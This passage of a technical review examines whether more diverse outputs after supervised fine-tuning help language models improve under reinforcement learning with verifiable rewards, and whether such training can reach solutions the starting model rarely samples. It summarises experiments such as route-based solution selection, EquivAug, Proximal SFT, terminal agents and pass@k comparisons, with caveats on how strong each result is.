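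Longer SFT can change nearly all of these at once, so measuring more checkpoints from the same kind of run wouldn't show which one matters.

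## Does making the starting model more diverse improve reinforcement learning?

The correlations so far don't show whether diversity itself helps. A more direct test is to make one starting model's outputs more diverse than another's, then train both with the same reinforcement learning. No team has changed diversity alone, but some have come much closer than others.

### Choosing solutions that take different routes

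Developers often have more correct solutions than they want to use for SFT, so they must choose which to keep. Zhang and colleagues, who counted mixed groups in two versions of Olmo 3 7B, chose them by *route*, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps in a solution. Their program turns each solution into a list of numbers, or fingerprint:

1. It splits the solution into steps at blank lines, linking words and the ends of sentences.
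2. It labels each step using fixed rules. One version has ten labels, including computation, verification, exploration and backtracking.
3. It counts how often each label occurs and which labels follow which. It also arranges the steps as a tree, where exploration opens a new branch and backtracking returns to an earlier point.
4. It puts the counts on a common scale, so that the distance between two fingerprints reflects how different the routes are.

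A solution that calculates straight to the answer therefore gets a very different fingerprint from one that tries several cases, backs up and checks its work. The program doesn't call a language model. Fingerprinting and selection took about three hours for a pool of about 2.1 million solutions on one machine without GPUs.

The researchers then picked two sets of equal size from the same pool. For the diverse set, they grouped solutions with similar fingerprints into clusters and drew from each cluster in proportion to its size. Within each cluster, they repeatedly added the solution farthest from those already picked. For the similar set, they took the solutions closest to the average fingerprint.

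Their main experiment used RLVE, a collection of programs that generate puzzles of adjustable difficulty and check the answers. They fine-tuned two copies of Olmo 3 7B, each on 50,000 solutions to easy puzzles of 64 kinds. They then trained both copies for the same 75 steps of GRPO on 384 kinds of puzzle, some harder. The test had 5,682 questions, including some harder than any in training.

On the 321 kinds of puzzle left out of SFT, the model trained on diverse solutions had a pass@8 16.9 points higher than the model trained on similar solutions. Both models had practised these kinds during reinforcement learning, so neither was seeing them for the first time in the test. Over the whole test, the diverse model solved 1,133 questions that the similar model missed, and missed only 53 that the similar model solved. We calculate from these figures that the diverse model solved about 41% of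 the questions and the similar model about 22%.

However, reinforcement learning may not have caused all of this difference between the final models. The diverse model already had higher coverage before reinforcement learning began, meaning there were fewer questions on which every attempt failed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finishing ahead doesn't establish that a model improved more during reinforcement learning.

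### What else the selection may change

The similar set is deliberately narrow, so comparing against it exaggerates the benefit a developer could expect. Zhang and colleagues also selected 100,000 solutions from each of three public datasets and trained Olmo 3 7B on them. Average accuracy in mathematics was 4.9 to 18.5 points higher with the diverse selection than with the similar one. The diverse selection's average scores were 1.2% to 10.8% higher in relative terms than those from random selection and several more elaborate methods, which would raise a score of 50 to between 50.6 and 55.4.

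The researchers also made these two comparisons at different points in training. They compared the diverse and similar models after only 8 or 16 of the 64 planned steps of reinforcement learning, when much of the gap probably still came directly from SFT. They compared the diverse selection with random selection and the other methods after all 64 steps, so that comparison is better evidence about the finished models.

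Selecting solutions by fingerprint can change how many solutions each puzzle has, as well as the variety of routes. In one pair of 50,000-solution sets, 5,910 puzzles had two or more solutions in the diverse set, compared with 10,482 in the similar set. Among solutions to the same puzzle, fingerprints were about 2.3 times as far apart in the diverse set as in the similar set. Yet both sets used about the same number of reasoning patterns per puzzle (32 and 31). The larger distances may therefore reflect different arrangements of the same patterns, or partly different wording, rather than different methods.

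A diverse set might also help because it draws on more teacher models, which have different knowledge. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues used a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, to write every solution. They selected diverse and similar sets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 solutions, with the same balance of subjects, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set. After the same reinforcement learning, the models trained on diverse sets scored 3.39 to 6.17 points higher on pass@8, averaged over ten sets of competition mathematics problems. The number of teachers can't explain this difference, but the diverse sets may have contained more useful problems.

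Their experiments on the number of teachers isolate the effect of diversity less well. In one case, pass@1 on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning was 34% with one teacher and 65% with twelve. But the lone teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model, so its weaknesses may explain part of the gap. In another series of runs, average pass@1 was lower with five teachers (21.5%) than with two (30.4%).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that diverse SFT helps by producing more mixed groups. Olmo 3 7B produced mixed groups on 51.6% of 64 mathematics problems before SFT, 54.7% after diverse SFT, and 46.9% after similar SFT. The two RLVE models differed in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But it is unclear whether the extra mixed groups caused the better results. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers could test this by filtering the groups so that both models train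 on the same number of mixed ones.

Nearly all of these results come from one training run per condition, so the size of any gap is uncertain. The direction of the gaps is more certain because it was the same across several models and tasks. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, the diverse model solved 53.6% of boards within 64 attempts, compared with 31.4% for the similar model.

### Rewriting solutions into equivalent ones

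Developers can also create variety by rewriting existing solutions. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with EquivAug, a method that uses the rules of algebra or logic. In one example, the original solution calculates how many pages a man writes in a year as 3 × 2 = 6, 6 × 2 = 12, and 12 × 52 = 624. A language model turns this into a single expression, ((3 × 2) × 2) × 52. A program regroups it, for instance as (3 × 2) × (2 × 52), and checks that the answer is still 624. A language model then writes out the new calculation in words.

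Researchers rewrote the premises of logic problems from the FOLIO dataset in equivalent forms, such as changing "if A, then B" to "if not B, then not A". This can lead an automatic theorem prover to a different proof, which a language model then explains in ordinary prose.

They compared EquivAug with three other kinds of SFT data: the dataset's own solutions, paraphrases of them, and correct solutions sampled from a fine-tuned model. All the models then had the same GRPO training. To measure path diversity, they sampled five solutions to each test problem and had a language model summarize the steps. They then measured how far each step in one solution was from the closest step in another, using embeddings. In this table of results on GSM8K, each cell gives path diversity, followed by accuracy before and after GRPO:

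| SFT data | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's own solutions | 0.113; 55.9% → 76.9% | 0.156; 63.6% → 83.0% | 0.095; 62.1% → 72.5% |
| Sampled solutions | 0.082; 55.7% → 74.4% | 0.109; 67.6% → 80.7% | 0.062; 66.4% → 71.9% |
| Paraphrases | 0.032; 62.3% → 74.5% | 0.193; 75.3% → 82.9% | 0.105; 72.2% → 75.2% |
| EquivAug | 0.120; 61.7% → 77.0% | 0.209; 73.4% → 83.1% | 0.110; 67.8% → 76.4% |

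EquivAug had the highest path diversity and the highest final accuracy with all three models. Liu, Chen and colleagues report an average rank correlation between path diversity and final accuracy of 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.67 on FOLIO, although the scores they list for FOLIO give 0.60. Accuracy before GRPO has a lower average rank correlation with final accuracy, at 0.33 on GSM8K and 0.47 on FOLIO. Paraphrases gave the best accuracy on GSM8K after SFT with every model, but never the best after GRPO. Each average comes from only three rankings of four methods, so the difference between the two correlations means little, especially on FOLIO.

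The comparison with paraphrases is the fairest, because both methods used about 30,000 examples. The EquivAug models were 0.6 to 4.4 points behind the paraphrase models before GRPO and 0.2 to 2.4 points ahead after it, so they gained more from GRPO, as the diversity explanation predicts. But with the two larger models, path diversity differed by less than 10% between the methods, which seems too little to explain the whole effect.

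EquivAug compares less favourably with training on the dataset's own solutions. The models trained on those solutions saw far fewer examples, were less accurate before GRPO, and gained more from it in all three cases. With the two Qwen models, EquivAug's final lead was less than 0.1 points, or about one test problem, which is well within the noise. A separate experiment seems to repeat the 1.5-billion-parameter EquivAug setup and gives the same accuracy after SFT, but 75.1% after GRPO instead of 77.0%.

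One FOLIO result contradicts the general pattern. The dataset has no written reasoning, so the researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-3B on only the labels "true", "false" and "uncertain". This model had almost no path diversity (0.0001), yet it reached 75.6% accuracy after GRPO, higher than the models trained on paraphrases or sampled solutions. It also had the highest accuracy before GRPO.

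### Changing how fine-tuning moves the weights

Dang and colleagues tested whether averaging an early and a late SFT checkpoint, which had improved pass@k, also gave a better start for reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train Gemma-2-2B on rephrased GSM8K problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B on rephrased MATH problems, none of which they had used for SFT. For each model, they compared starting from the last SFT checkpoint, an early one with the best pass@4, and the averaged one.

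The averaged models reached a higher pass@1 with less training data than either alternative. The last SFT checkpoints improved slowly, which Dang and colleagues attribute to poor coverage. But the averaged models started with both higher pass@1 and better coverage than the last checkpoints, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

The early checkpoints are more informative because they improved faster than the last ones despite starting with lower pass@1, so higher initial accuracy can't explain the difference. Loss of plasticity during SFT still can, because the early checkpoints had less SFT and their weights had presumably moved less. The averaged checkpoints have the same ambiguity as the Rejuvenation method.

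*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits how quickly the model can become confident during SFT. The method compares each token's probability with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the probability has risen by 28% (from 10% to 12.8%, for example), the token stops contributing to the update until the copy is refreshed. A token can still become very likely, but only over several refreshes. The limit mostly affected words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long reasoning.

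They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on long mathematical solutions and then trained them with a variant of GRPO. The table gives average single-answer accuracy before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | SFT method | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 48.0% → 52.4% | 57.9% → 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Proximal | 47.0% → 53.3% | 61.3% → 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 36.8% → 40.5% | 50.5% → 53.2% |
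| Llama-3.1-8B | Proximal | 35.9% → 41.8% | 59.3% → 62.0% |

In mathematics, the models with Proximal SFT started reinforcement learning about a point behind and finished about a point ahead. They had higher entropy throughout, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this let them explore more and catch up quickly after a slow start. This comparison is useful because the starting accuracies were similar. On the other tasks, most of the final lead existed before reinforcement learning. With Llama, both versions gained 2.7 points.

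Besides preserving variety, Proximal SFT protected abilities that ordinary SFT damaged, such as following instructions, and these could help a model learn. The Qwen models also had different amounts of SFT, because the researchers used the checkpoint from step 700 for ordinary SFT and step 1,300 for Proximal SFT. After reinforcement learning, they again chose the checkpoints that did best in mathematics, which makes a one-point lead harder to interpret.

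### Training agents to predict the results of their commands

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Such agents usually learn from recordings of successful work, which contain both the commands and the terminal's responses. Ordinary SFT trains the model to predict only the commands. The researchers also trained it to predict the responses, which make up about 45% of the text. This change affected how varied the agents remained during reinforcement learning, although the researchers hadn't set out to increase diversity.

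They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the same 50,000 recordings with each method and then gave every model 135 steps of GRPO. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks. This table gives the results before and after GRPO:

| Model | SFT trained it to predict | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Commands | 4.5% → 5.6% | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | Commands and responses | 4.4% → 7.2% | 16 → 17 |
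| Qwen3-8B | Commands | 9.2% → 12.3% | 22 → 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Commands and responses | 7.9% → 11.0% | 20 → 24 |

The benefit differed by model size. In the 4-billion-parameter models, learning to predict responses led to a larger gain in accuracy per attempt, while coverage rose by one task with either method. In the 8-billion-parameter models, both methods raised accuracy per attempt by 3.1 points, but coverage rose by four tasks with learning to predict responses and fell by one with the other method. These are small numbers of tasks, but a code-editing test with 225 tasks gives clearer support at the smaller size. The model that had learned to predict responses improved from 1.0% to 13.9%, while the other improved from 1.4% to 9.7%.

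Entropy at the start of GRPO didn't predict this. The two 4-billion-parameter models began with similar entropy and similar rewards on the training tasks. Late in training, entropy rose in the model that had learned to predict responses, while in the other it fell and only partly recovered. The choice of tasks may matter, because entropy measured on attempts at Terminal-Bench already differed between the two methods by step 100 of the 781 SFT steps.

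An average also may not show where the variety is. After GRPO, agents trained with either method were about as uncertain as each other about the first few tokens of a command, but those that had learned to predict responses were more uncertain about later tokens, such as file paths and settings. In one task that only such an agent solved, it tried different emulator launch settings one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked.

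Raising entropy alone had little effect. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of the agent trained only on commands until its entropy matched the other agent's. Its pass rates changed by at most 0.7 points, and it solved no additional tasks. Adding response prediction to the reinforcement learning stage produced the highest entropy but not the best coverage.

A plausible alternative explanation is that an agent that can better predict what a command will do may learn more from reinforcement learning, regardless of its diversity. Ordinary SFT made the model worse at predicting terminal responses, and training on the responses prevented this. The timing of this training also mattered, since agents that learned to predict responses first and commands afterwards did no better on Terminal-Bench than those trained only on commands.

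### Accuracy, coverage, speed and model size

The evidence that a more diverse starting model helps is stronger for coverage than for accuracy per attempt. Of two Qwen3-4B models each trained on 200,000 puzzle solutions, the one given diverse solutions led at all fifteen levels of difficulty, by 1.5 to 7.4 points in accuracy per attempt and 3.4 to 10.4 points in coverage. Proximal SFT improved accuracy per attempt in mathematics by only about a point, and the 8-billion-parameter terminal agents gained coverage but lost some accuracy per attempt. Most of the evidence on coverage comes from one team's route-selection experiments.

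The evidence is less clear on whether diverse models learn faster. The averaged checkpoints improved with less data, while the models trained with Proximal SFT improved slowly at first. Many of these runs were short, with 75 steps on the puzzles and 135 on the terminal tasks. Misra and colleagues found that very different starting models performed about equally after 40,000 steps, so some of these leads might shrink with longer training.

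Nearly all the trained models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The exception is a 14-billion-parameter model in a comparison by Zhang, Wu and Li, which used SFT solutions from either one teacher or several and tested the models on 300 mathematics problems. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using several teachers raised pass@64 after reinforcement learning from 21.7% to 33.3%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain was only 1.3 points, or four problems. Larger models may benefit less from varied examples, but each condition was run only once, and the sets of solutions differed in their teachers as well as their solution routes.

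## Can reinforcement learning reach solutions the starting model almost never samples?

The strictest version of the claim about reinforcement learning is that training can make the starting model more likely to produce solutions it already samples, but can never lead it to new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for roughly this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, based on comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), with many samples per problem.

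For mathematics, they started from pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and several versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For programming and visual mathematics, they started from models that were already fine-tuned. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and drew hundreds of answers to each problem, or more than a thousand in some tests.

With one answer per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With tens or hundreds of answers, the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead with 128 samples. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports the same pattern after GRPO training, on problems from the 2023 AMC:

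| Samples per problem | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.5% | 62.4% | 84.0% | 90.1% | 98.4% | 100% |
| After GRPO | 73.5% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 89.7% | 95.8% | 97.5% |

With so many attempts, a model can be right by luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. This table shows how many of those problems had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning:

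| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Luck therefore explains few of the solved problems, at least on GSM8K, where the sample is largest. The programming results also support this conclusion, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance.

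Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model could solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar check on 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong at temperature 0 before reinforcement learning but got right afterward. Before training, the model solved these problems in 23.5% of its samples on average, and it solved all 29 within 64 samples.

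Lost diversity explains only part of the drop in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Unlike reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions increased coverage. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces solved more problems than the original at every number of samples.

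### What the crossover leaves open

The 2023 AMC test has only 40 problems, so the final gap in the first table is a single problem. The starting model also solved all 40 with 256 samples, so the test can show that training made a model lose solutions, but not whether training could add any.

A drop in total coverage can also hide new solutions. If a model learns to solve four problems and forgets how to solve ten, its coverage falls by six. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* makes a related objection, that a model whose samples are still varied may score higher when many samples are drawn, even if reinforcement learning taught the other model something new. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training a model only on hard problems eventually lowered its overall pass@128 but steadily raised its pass@128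 on problems the starting model couldn't solve. The overall decline came mainly from forgetting problems the starting model could solve.

Yue and colleagues give more evidence that the trained model's solutions aren't new. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 solutions from the starting model and 16 from the trained model, then calculated the starting model's *perplexity* on each solution. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to an average probability of one half. The trained model's solutions had low perplexities, similar to those of the solutions the starting model was most likely to write.

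But a solution can have a low perplexity and still be very rare. The solution in the earlier example has twenty even-odds decisions, so a model writes it about once in a million attempts. If it is 1,000 tokens long and all its other tokens are certain, its perplexity is only 1.01.

Short training might also explain why these models didn't go further. One of the programming models had only 832 steps of reinforcement learning. But in Yue and colleagues' experiment, more training made coverage worse, with pass@1 on the training problems rising from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight helped only slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128, although the bandit analysis by Dang and colleagues suggests such a penalty should preserve alternative solutions.

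Yue and colleagues found little difference between six common reinforcement learning algorithms, but the choice of algorithm may matter more than their result suggests. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) tested variants that put more weight on hard problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, GRPO reduced the slope of the pass@k curve from 0.39 to 0.34, so the trained model gained less from extra samples. One such variant kept the slope at 0.39. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come from how GRPO weights problems, rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

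### Problems that extra samples don't solve

A better test of the ceiling needs problems that the starting model fails to solve even with many samples. In *MATH-Beyond* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues built such a benchmark from two public datasets of high-school mathematics. They had open models with up to 8 billion parameters attempt each problem 1,024 times, and kept 181 problems that at least one model never solved, including 41 that none solved.

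Two models trained with reinforcement learning, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, did poorly even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The second may even have been trained on some of the problems, since the benchmark draws on the DeepScaleR dataset.

A trained model could solve some problems on such a benchmark even if reinforcement learning had not improved it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, so the starting models would probably solve a few of the problems if they tried them again without any training. We can credit reinforcement learning only if the trained model does better than the starting models do in this second round of attempts.

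Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, tracked accuracy on each of the 30 test problems from the 2025 AIME during the training of Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Math, which starts from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 pretrained model. Noukhovitch labelled a problem "hard" if the starting model failed it in all 32 attempts and split the rest into a medium group, with an average pass@1 of 3.8%, and an easy group, with 22.7%. Accuracy on the easy problems rose greatly and accounted for most of the rise in average accuracy. At the end of training, the model still failed most of the hard problems in all 32 attempts.

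Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, because the model improves most where it is already good, and proposes a training method called Never Give Up to counter it. The AIME problems were used only for testing, so the effect there isn't simply the result of groups in which every sample failed. What the model learned from its training problems evidently helped little with the hardest test problems.

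The starting model also strongly influences which problems improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares eighteen training runs from two starting models. Independent runs from the same model tended to improve the same problems, but the set of problems that improved differed between the two models. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do, though it doesn't show that diversity is the reason.

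### Never sampled, or sampled too rarely?

A model that fails a problem in all 32 attempts may still learn to solve it through training. This table shows how likely a model is to fail every attempt at a problem, depending on its true chance of success. The last column gives the expected number of successes if, during training, the model attempts each of 1,000 equally hard problems 48 times, as in the runs by Kang and colleagues.

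| Chance of success per attempt | All 32 attempts fail | All 1,024 attempts fail | Expected successes in 48,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 0.003% | 480 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 36% | 48 |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 90% | 4.8 |
| 0.001% | 99.97% | 99% | 0.48 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model would nearly always fail to solve the problem in a 32-sample test, but the training run would find about 48 successes across the whole set. At 0.001%, it would probably find none. The model can produce a solution in both cases, but whether training finds one depends on how many samples it draws.

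*QuestA* (2025) proves that training has a substantial chance of never updating the model if correct solutions are all rarer than some threshold and the total sampling budget is about one over that threshold. For example, if each sample has a one in 100,000 chance of being correct, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 samples will all fail. Foster and colleagues' lower bound implies a similar limit for algorithms that explore more cleverly.

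The limit on answer length matters too. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examines 160 training problems that a model never solved in the first thirty steps of a run. With 64 samples each, the starting model solved 24% of them, and the share was still rising. When answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, it solved 44%. The starting model could therefore solve many of these problems when given more attempts or more room to reason.

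Even so, such successes may be too rare for efficient training. If a model solves a problem 3% of the time, a group of sixteen rollouts contains at least one success only 39% of the time. In the same study, the model's success rate on problems it had solved between one and six times in eight rose by 16 to 18 percentage points by the next time it trained on them. On problems it had almost always failed or almost always solved, the rate rose by only 2 to 5 points.

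Because success is so rare on these problems, it is difficult to tell which ones are truly hard. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) ran the same labelling procedure five times and found between 145 and 150 hard problems each time. Combining the runs under one rule left 74 hard problems, while another rule gave 228. Studies comparing "hard" and "easy" problems may therefore reach different results partly because they drew different numbers of samples or combined them differently.

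A model can sample a correct solution without learning from it. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found that many hard problems stayed unsolved even when some rollouts were correct. Existing sampling and optimization techniques didn't fix this. Chen, He and Zhao link the failure to low similarity among the updates from these problems. But *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* cautions that hard problems supply fewer correct rollouts, so estimates of those updates are also less precise.

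### Solutions made of familiar parts

A model may be able to carry out every step of a solution that it never writes in full. Qu describes a 2025 experiment in which Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues taught models separate functions, such as f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the models used this ability in new settings. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent.

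Qu proposes measuring two things before training. *Full-solution support* is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of samples. *Primitive coverage* is how well it performs each component skill when the researcher supplies the intermediate result and states which operation comes next. Qu measures primitive coverage by the success rate of the weakest component, because one unreliable step can make the whole solution wrong.

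These measures separate three situations:

- If the model has the skills and already samples full solutions, reinforcement learning should mainly make those solutions more reliable. Pass@1 rises a lot, while pass@k with many samples rises little. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, pass@k with many samples even ended up below the starting model's.
- If it has the skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination, provided that training finds some successes.
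- If a skill is missing, developers may need to teach it first, for example through mid-training or SFT.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any tens. Applying F and then G to 84217 gives 42178 and then 72178. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every intermediate step was right.

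Qu gave three small models different SFT and then 150 updates of GRPO. This table shows the share of 150 new problems that each model solved at least once in 64 samples, before and after GRPO:

| SFT examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
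| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

After SFT on F and G separately, all three models could do both operations almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from GRPO, so having the component skills was not enough. Gemma did improve, although it had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 samples each. Its logs show that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples each, and those rare successes were apparently enough to get learning started.

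A model can therefore learn to solve a problem even if the starting model's samples never solved it. Gemma went from solving none of the test problems to solving half of them, because it learned from successes on other problems. In these experiments, the starting model's samples did limit what it could learn when they included no successes on *any* of the problems it could have learned from.

The results favor full-solution support over primitive coverage as a predictor. After SFT on F and 300 combinations, the models got G right at most 1% of the time when Qu tested it by itself, but they sometimes used it correctly inside complete solutions. GRPO then raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring component skills as well as full solutions gives better predictions than measuring full solutions alone.

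Reinforcement learning also extended what the models could solve without adding much variety to their samples. After GRPO, the Gemma models trained on F and G separately had an average pass@1 of 47.6% and a pass@64 of 50.0%. They solved a given problem either almost every time or almost never, so a user would gain little by drawing more samples.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar result in ordinary language, using questions that required both recalling learned facts and reading new ones. When SFT had taught the two skills separately, reinforcement learning on these combined questions raised pass@k above the starting model's, and the lead persisted at 512 samples. When SFT had instead used the combined questions, the starting model caught up with the trained one by 32 samples.

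A solution that appears once in 10,000 samples could easily be missed in 512, so Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning created a mechanism missing from the starting model is too strong. Before reinforcement learning, the model already answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions, so training had plenty of successes to learn from. Still, its remaining mistakes changed in kind. The first error came on average 18.5% of the way through the reasoning before training and 71.8% of the way through afterwards.

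### Training for longer, or starting earlier

Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced ProRL in 2025 to test whether much longer training expands what a model can solve. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a later version, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained for more than 3,000 steps across five domains. The developers periodically replaced the reference model used for the KL penalty, so the penalty didn't keep pulling the model back to its starting point. Both pass@1 and pass@k continued to improve during training.

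*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares a ProRL model with its starting model on puzzles where the task is to find a valid colouring of a graph. On graphs with 15 vertices, the starting model solved 10% of puzzles with one sample, 60% with 16, and all of them with 512. The ProRL model solved them all with one sample. Training therefore made the model much more reliable on these puzzles, but it didn't solve any that the starting model couldn't solve with enough samples.

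The results on graphs with 20 vertices are harder to explain that way. The starting model solved none of these with one or two samples, while the ProRL model solved 88% with one and 98% with two. The ProRL model had probably learned a method that carried over to larger graphs. *The Invisible Leash* also lists tasks on which the ProRL model's coverage shrank, so prolonged training doesn't expand coverage on every task. In mathematics, the Nemotron model that did poorly on MATH-Beyond was trained with ProRL.

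*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using problems that became progressively harder to solve within the permitted answer length. The pretrained model could almost never find the hardest solutions, even with 1,024 samples. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably find them within 16 samples. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers, improved results faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning continued to improve them. A short experiment would have wrongly suggested that rejection fine-tuning was the better method.

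Developers can also apply reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from partway through pretraining, as Bansal, Mohri and colleagues did in *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*. On MATH, this raised pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5% to 10%. The gain at pass@32 suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow a model's coverage. Qu notes that, in the same work, SFT followed by reinforcement learning tended to concentrate the model's outputs.

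Skipping SFT allowed coverage to grow, but the models trained with only reinforcement learning never caught up on MATH with models that had SFT, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards. Worked solutions can teach mathematics that an early checkpoint would take a very long time to discover from its own attempts.

### Using easier problems as steps

Training on problems of graded difficulty can bring a solution within reach that the starting model almost never samples. Suppose that harder problems require more decisions of the same kind, and a problem is solved only if every decision is right. The table shows how many groups of eight rollouts would be mixed, depending on the model's chance of getting one decision right:

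| Chance of getting one decision right | Problems with 2 decisions | Problems with 4 decisions | Problems with 8 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53% | 6% | 0.05% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 89% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 97% | 99% |

At first, the model can learn much only from the easiest problems. If practice on them raises its chance of making the right decision from 0.3 to 0.7, more than a third of groups on the hardest problems, which require eight decisions, become mixed, and the model can then learn from those problems directly. If it had trained only on the hardest problems from the start, only about one group in 1,900 would have been mixed.

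*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) demonstrates this on the task of finding a path through a graph. The starting model never found a correct answer to the hard version, so ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Rewards for partial progress, incentives for more diverse attempts, and better ways of assigning credit to individual steps also failed. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually enabled the model to solve the hard version.

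Encouraging a model to vary its attempts doesn't help if none of them succeed, but training on easier problems can teach it something that makes success possible.

Easier problems help only if they exercise the skill the model lacks. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which easy problems contained only easy decisions, while hard problems also contained four difficult ones. GRPO reached 99.1% on the easy problems but stayed at 0% on the hard ones, because the easy problems offered no practice at the difficult decisions.

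The proposed method instead showed the model written guidance when its own attempts weren't enough. It then trained on a guided answer only if it was correct and better than the unguided ones. An average of 7.4 such answers per run was enough to bring accuracy on the hard problems to 99.5%, because many of those problems involved the same difficult decisions. Training directly on the guidance, which contained systematic errors, reached only 12.8%. *QuestA* applies a similar idea to mathematics by including part of the solution in the prompt and having the model finish it.

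Useful intermediate problems can be hard to find in real tasks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models sometimes began to solve previously unsolved programming problems suddenly, after hundreds or thousands of training steps. Early training with more detailed rewards helped, as did reusing successful attempts. But adding loosely related families of problems didn't reliably make learning easier, and the researchers warn that some hard problems may have no natural sequence of easier ones leading up to them.

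Transfer between problems also varies widely. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, training on a teacher's worked solution raised success on the problems it covered from 12% to 59%, but didn't help with neighbouring problems. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, the model improved as much on software tasks it had never trained on as on those it had, with pass@1 rising from 44% to 77%. Software tasks may share more steps, such as finding the relevant file and running the tests, whereas a hard mathematics problem can depend on an idea that few other problems use.

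## Can diversity be recovered after it is lost?

If users or developers can easily restore lost diversity, losing it limits later improvement much less. They can try to restore it while sampling from the model, fine-tuning it again, or training it with reinforcement learning. But researchers have tested many of the proposed remedies only as prevention, on models that hadn't yet lost diversity.

### Raising the temperature

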